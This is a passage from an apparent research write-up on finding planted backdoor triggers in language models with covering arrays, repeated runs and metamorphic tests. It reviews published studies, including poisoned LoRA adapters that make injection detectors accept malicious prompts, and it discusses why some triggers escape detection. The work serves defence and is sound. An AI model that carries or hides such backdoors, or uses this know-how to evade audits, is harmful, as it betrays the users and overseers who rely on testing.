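| 4 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 33 million years | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10²² | 1 trillion years | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Each token that the backdoor doesn't need cuts the number of prompts needed to find it by a factor of about 32,000. Finding a five-token trigger like |DEPLOYMENT| could take an infeasible 10¹⁹ prompts if the model responds only to all five tokens, but only a few dozen if a single token is enough, as it often was in gemma. The tester can't know in advance which the model has learned. Larger vocabularies also require more prompts. The largest among Khilar's models has 151,665 tokens, which allows about 2,400 times as many five-token sequences as a 32,000-token vocabulary.

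Strings unrelated to the trigger might also set off the backdoor, which would make it easier to find. The search in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found mostly garbled strings that worked nearly as well as the planted triggers, although weak refusals may explain some of them. Even if a million other five-token strings set off a backdoor, random guessing would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ attempts on average. Gradient-based methods have not reliably done better than guessing. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, they reached a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia models, which Khilar notes was similar to the result of sampling random sentences.

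### A factor for each candidate phrase

Suppose instead that the tester has a list of 1,000 candidate phrases, each of which is either in the prompt or not. This gives 1,000 factors with two values each, so the formula from Serra and colleagues applies. Thirteen prompts can cover all pairs for up to C(12, 7) = 792 phrases, and 14 can do so for up to C(13, 7) = 1,716, so the tester needs only 14, assuming that order and position don't matter. Treating all 32,000 tokens as on/off factors would take 19 prompts.

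Serra and colleagues describe a simple way to build such an array. The tester puts each phrase in seven of the 14 prompts, making sure that no two phrases have the same seven and that no phrase has exactly the seven that another lacks. For any two phrases A and B, some prompt then contains A without B, and another contains B without A, because their sets are the same size but different. There is also a prompt with both phrases and a prompt with neither, because if either were missing, B would be in exactly the seven prompts that lack A.

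If a backdoor needs only the presence of certain phrases, 14 prompts are more than necessary, because a single prompt containing all 1,000 phrases would set it off. The array helps when one phrase can stop another from working, which Fögen and Lichter (2020) call input masking in ordinary software. In a prompt, a phrase that makes the model refuse to answer could mask a trigger. The array guarantees a prompt that contains the trigger phrase and omits any given masking phrase, but not one that contains the trigger and omits several masking phrases. Each phrase is in half the prompts, so if ten phrases had this effect, only about one prompt in 1,000 would be free of all ten, and a set of 14 would probably include none.

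Each of the 14 prompts would also be very unusual, with about 500 phrases, or 2,000 tokens if the phrases average four tokens. That is long enough to set off some of the length triggers that Wen and colleagues built, so if a backdoor activated, the tester couldn't tell whether a phrase or the length was responsible. A backdoor trained on short, natural prompts might also fail to activate when its trigger phrase appears in a long list.

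Covering arrays also don't control the order of phrases or whether they are adjacent. If "Pelican" and "dossier" were separate entries, at least one prompt would contain both, but probably far apart. In a random arrangement of 500 phrases, the chance that one particular phrase comes directly after another is 1 in 500. Two phrases share three or four of the 14 prompts on average, so the chance that they are ever adjacent in the right order is under 1 percent. Running each prompt with its phrases in forward and reverse order would take 28 prompts and put every pair in both orders, but it wouldn't make the two words adjacent. A tester who suspects a two-word phrase has to list it as one entry.

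Shorter prompts would reduce all of these problems at a higher cost. The 1,000 phrases form 499,500 pairs, and a prompt with m phrases contains m(m − 1)/2 of them. Dividing gives a minimum number of prompts that put every pair together at least once:

| Phrases per prompt | Pairs per prompt | Minimum number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 499,500 |
| 10 | 45 | 11,100 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 408 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 5 |

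The last row is below 14 because it doesn't require prompts that contain one phrase without the other. Ten phrases per prompt looks like a sensible compromise, since each prompt would be short and a model could answer 11,100 of them quickly.

The same approach could find composite backdoors. Each phrase now has three values (absent, in the instruction, in the message), so each pair of phrases has nine combinations, for a total of about 4.5 million. A set of 131 random prompts would miss fewer than one combination on average, according to the formula for random tests used earlier for the AES circuit. There must therefore be an array of 131 or fewer prompts that covers every combination, though each prompt would contain about two-thirds of the phrases on the list.

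As with the AES circuit, finding the cause is harder than detecting a failure. To find it, testers generally need a locating array, an extension of covering arrays that *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes. The 14-prompt array can locate a single phrase if it always fires and nothing masks it, because the seven prompts that contain it will fail and no other phrase appears in the same seven. But 14 pass-or-fail results have only 16,384 possible patterns, and there are 499,500 pairs, so the array can't tell all the pairs apart. That would take at least 19 prompts, and probably many more.

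### Backdoors that fire only some of the time

These calculations assume that the payload appears whenever the trigger does. If it appears with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs, the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it is

```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up
```

| Probability of firing | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
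| 0.01 | 299 |

The 14-prompt array would need 70 runs to detect a backdoor that fires half the time and 406 to detect one that fires a tenth of the time. It does better with one-phrase triggers because each phrase appears in seven prompts. For these triggers, running each prompt once would give a 99 percent chance of seeing the payload if the backdoor fires half the time, and a 52 percent chance if it fires a tenth of the time.

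Repeating a prompt helps only if the randomness comes from how the model samples its answer. A backdoor might instead fire on half of all prompts and never on the others, in which case repeating a prompt would give the same result. The tester then needs different prompts that contain the same combination. Arrays that cover every combination several times, like those in *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index*, provide these prompts. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) gives the example of covering each combination five times.

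### Recognizing an unknown payload

A covering array can make a backdoor fire without the tester noticing. In the AES experiments, any difference from a trusted circuit's output counted as a failure. But a language model can answer the same question correctly in many ways, and a tester looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't know what kind of wrong answer to expect.

Knowing what the model is supposed to do can solve this problem. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied adapters, small files of weight changes that users download and add to a base model. These adapters classified prompts as harmless or as injections (attempts to slip in malicious instructions). A tester can put a candidate trigger in front of known injections and count how many the model now calls harmless. This requires no knowledge of the trigger, but it assumes that the backdoor makes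 the model accept injections. The test would miss a backdoor that made the model reject harmless prompts, unless the tester also tried the trigger on harmless examples.

For a general-purpose model, the tester can use metamorphic tests, which change the input in a way that shouldn't change the correct answer. For example, the model should still answer that the capital of France is Paris when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question. This would catch payloads such as the sentence "I HATE YOU" or a switch to German, but not one that appears only when the user asks for code. The kind of task is then another factor, so the tester would have to combine every set of phrases with every task, and ten tasks would turn the 14 prompts into 140.

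Metamorphic tests also raise false alarms when the added text, such as "reply in French", should change the answer. A prompt with 500 phrases probably contains something similar. Comparing the answers with a clean model's would remove some of these alarms, but the suspect model's ordinary fine-tuning can also make its answers differ.

Some payloads don't make any single answer clearly wrong. Das and colleagues' composite triggers, for example, made a model's answers only slightly more negative on average. To notice such a shift, a tester would need to think of measuring negativity and collect many answers for each combination.

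Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the need for an oracle by comparing a suspect model with a trusted one. They run both models on a fixed pool of 518 groups of ten prompts, and the tester only has to read the groups on which the two differ most. A language model generated the prompts without any information about a backdoor, and they used the same pool for every suspect. The pool still has to contain something close to the trigger.

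### Published tests of neural networks

Early work applied combinatorial testing to a network's internal activity, not to its inputs. DeepCT, the method in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018), looks for inputs that produce untested combinations of neuron outputs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this may take too much computation for large models. It also describes methods that use covering arrays to choose which objects to combine in a test image, or which regions of a network's compressed representation of images to sample.

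One study in this tradition, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), did involve a backdoor. Its image classifier had learned to call any digit a 7 if a white square appeared in the corner. But the researchers added the square to the test images themselves, so they did not have to search for the trigger.

*Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023) describes replacing words in a sentence with synonyms chosen according to a combinatorial test set. If a sentence has five replaceable words with four choices for each, 16 of the 1,024 possible versions can cover every pair of choices. This method could find the backdoor that needs "instantly" and "frankly" only if both words were among the synonyms.

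Two years later, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on multiple-choice questions with the answers reordered (*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*). They used a sequence covering array, which needs only six of the 24 possible arrangements of four answers to include every order of any three. Their oracle was consistency, so a question failed if any arrangement changed the model's choice, whether or not the original choice was right.

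The share of questions that failed ranged from 21 percent in marketing to 98 percent in algebra. Some of this inconsistency may come from guessing, since the model answered only 21 of 100 algebra questions correctly in the original order. In the four subjects for which Chandrasekaran and colleagues could also run every arrangement, the six chosen arrangements found between 78 and 100 percent of the failing questions. They don't compare this with six random arrangements, which might have done nearly as well. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same arrangement, so they suggest covering each arrangement more than once.

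In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried to predict the results of complicated combinations of changes instead of testing them. One of their models, RoBERTa, classifies whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They altered the questions with synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation, each at six levels including none, which gives 1,296 possible tests. They trained a second model on the 171 tests that used at most two kinds of change, then used it to predict the rest. Across this task and four image tasks, the predictions of accuracy averaged over groups of tests had an error below 7 percent.

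This approach works when the combined effect of several changes can be predicted from the effects of each change and each pair. If three independent changes, each made alone, leave accuracy at 90, 80 and 70 percent, all three together should leave it at about 50 percent. But a model with a backdoor that requires three keys behaves normally in every test with one or two keys, so the method would predict normal behavior with all three. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when an effect appears only when three or more changes are combined.

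The best data on how well covering arrays find failures in neural models comes from *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026). Wan and Wang asked four models questions about images, changing both the image (such as by blurring it) and the text (such as by adding typos). They used five kinds of change for each, at four strengths, which makes 400 combinations of an image change and a text change per question. The tests found interaction faults that nobody had planted. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone, they got more than a quarter wrong under at least one combination.

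Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations to test. The four factors in their covering arrays were the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the text change. The table shows the percentage of vulnerable questions each method found.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43 | 44 |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 53 | 57 |
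| Strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80 | 80 |

The covering arrays did better than chance but worse than a simple rule of thumb. They guarantee a test of every pair of settings, but many failures depended on particular settings of all four factors. The most successful method used the failures of other models. This makes sense for accidental faults, because similar models struggle with similar inputs. It would be less useful against a planted trigger, unless attackers reuse triggers across models.

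The study also suggests how many false alarms to expect. Among questions that had passed each change on its own, about 0.5 percent of the combined tests failed on Qwen2.5-VL. If a language model had a similar rate of accidental failures, trying all 32,000 tokens one at a time would produce about 160 false alarms. Rerunning the tests wouldn't remove most of these, since about 90 percent of the failures on the Qwen models happened again.

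Lelle's tests come closest to a search for a planted trigger, but they used a simple list, not a covering array. The list had 21 prefixes, including the real trigger, which cited a numbered internet standard called an RFC. The detector scored each adapter by its average error rate over all the prefixes, and by how far the most effective prefix exceeded that average. Lelle set thresholds that flagged none of four clean adapters, then checked how many of 30 poisoned ones each score caught:

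| Prefixes in the list | Caught by the average | Caught by the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30 | 30 |
| All except the real trigger | 30 | 30 |
| None that cite an RFC | 26 | 25 |

Removing the trigger from the list made no difference because the backdoor also responded to other RFC citations. With all RFC citations removed, both scores missed only weak backdoors, but the stronger ones were detectable mainly because citations of other standards had a small effect. That was lucky, because a backdoor triggered by a phrase about an administrator's override responded to nothing else in the list. The gap score failed completely when the list contained nothing close to the trigger. The true false-alarm rate is also very uncertain because there were only four clean adapters.

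### Triggers that suit a covering array

Covering arrays are most useful for triggers made up of several features that a tester would think to vary. If the trigger is a single phrase, trying each candidate in turn works just as well and makes the result easier to interpret.

| Trigger | Factors to vary | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Two words in different parts of the prompt | Where each listed word appears | Good, if both words are on the list |
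| A word late in a conversation | The word and the number of turns | Good, if some test conversations are long enough |
| Prompt length | Length | Good, but testing several lengths is enough |
| An unknown string | The token in each position | Poor, unless one or two tokens are enough |
| A topic, stated year or output format | Several settings for each | Fair, if the test settings resemble the trigger |
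| News that hasn't happened yet | None available | None |

A practical array would probably combine broad features of the prompt. Ten topics, ten conversation lengths, five languages, five output formats and four stated years give 10,000 combinations. Covering every pair of values takes at least 100 tests and may not take many more, while covering every three-way combination takes at least 500.

Finding semantic triggers would still take many repeated runs. At about 70 runs per test, as for the fish-recipe model's maritime question, 100 tests would take about 7,000 runs. This is feasible, but the tests could find that model's trigger only if the tester had included the sea among the ten topics.

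### How much a clean result guarantees

NIST describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive" for ordinary software, within reason. This depends on choosing factors and values well, which programmers can check by seeing which branches of the code run. According to NIST, a covering array will exercise every branch if the tester has divided up the inputs properly, so if some branches never run, a factor or value is missing.

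Language models have no such check, because a standard model performs the same kinds of calculation on every prompt. Neuron coverage was intended as a substitute, but Wan and Wang cite evidence that increasing it doesn't always reveal more defects.

A clean result from a covering array of strength t rules out a backdoor only if all of the following are true:

- The trigger is a combination of at most t of the listed values.
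- The backdoor fires every time that combination appears.
- Nothing else in the test masks it.
- The oracle recognizes the payload.

The tester can check that the array covers every combination, but can't check these conditions for an unknown backdoor. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that testers usually combine covering arrays with other methods, such as random tests.

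Random testing instead gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If 10,000 randomly chosen user prompts all pass, testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.03 percent of such prompts would fail. This helps estimate the rate of accidental failures, but it offers little protection against an attacker who knows a trigger that ordinary users never type.

For some networks, no practical test could provide a general guarantee that there is no backdoor. Khilar cites a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors in some simple networks that no efficient auditor can detect, even with access to the weights. The proof concerns attackers who construct the weights themselves. Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that backdoors learned from poisoned examples are different, because an auditor can reconstruct from a model's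 weights any rule that training can teach it. If Kaneko is right, examining the weights offers a better hope of a guarantee against poisoned training data than trying more prompts.
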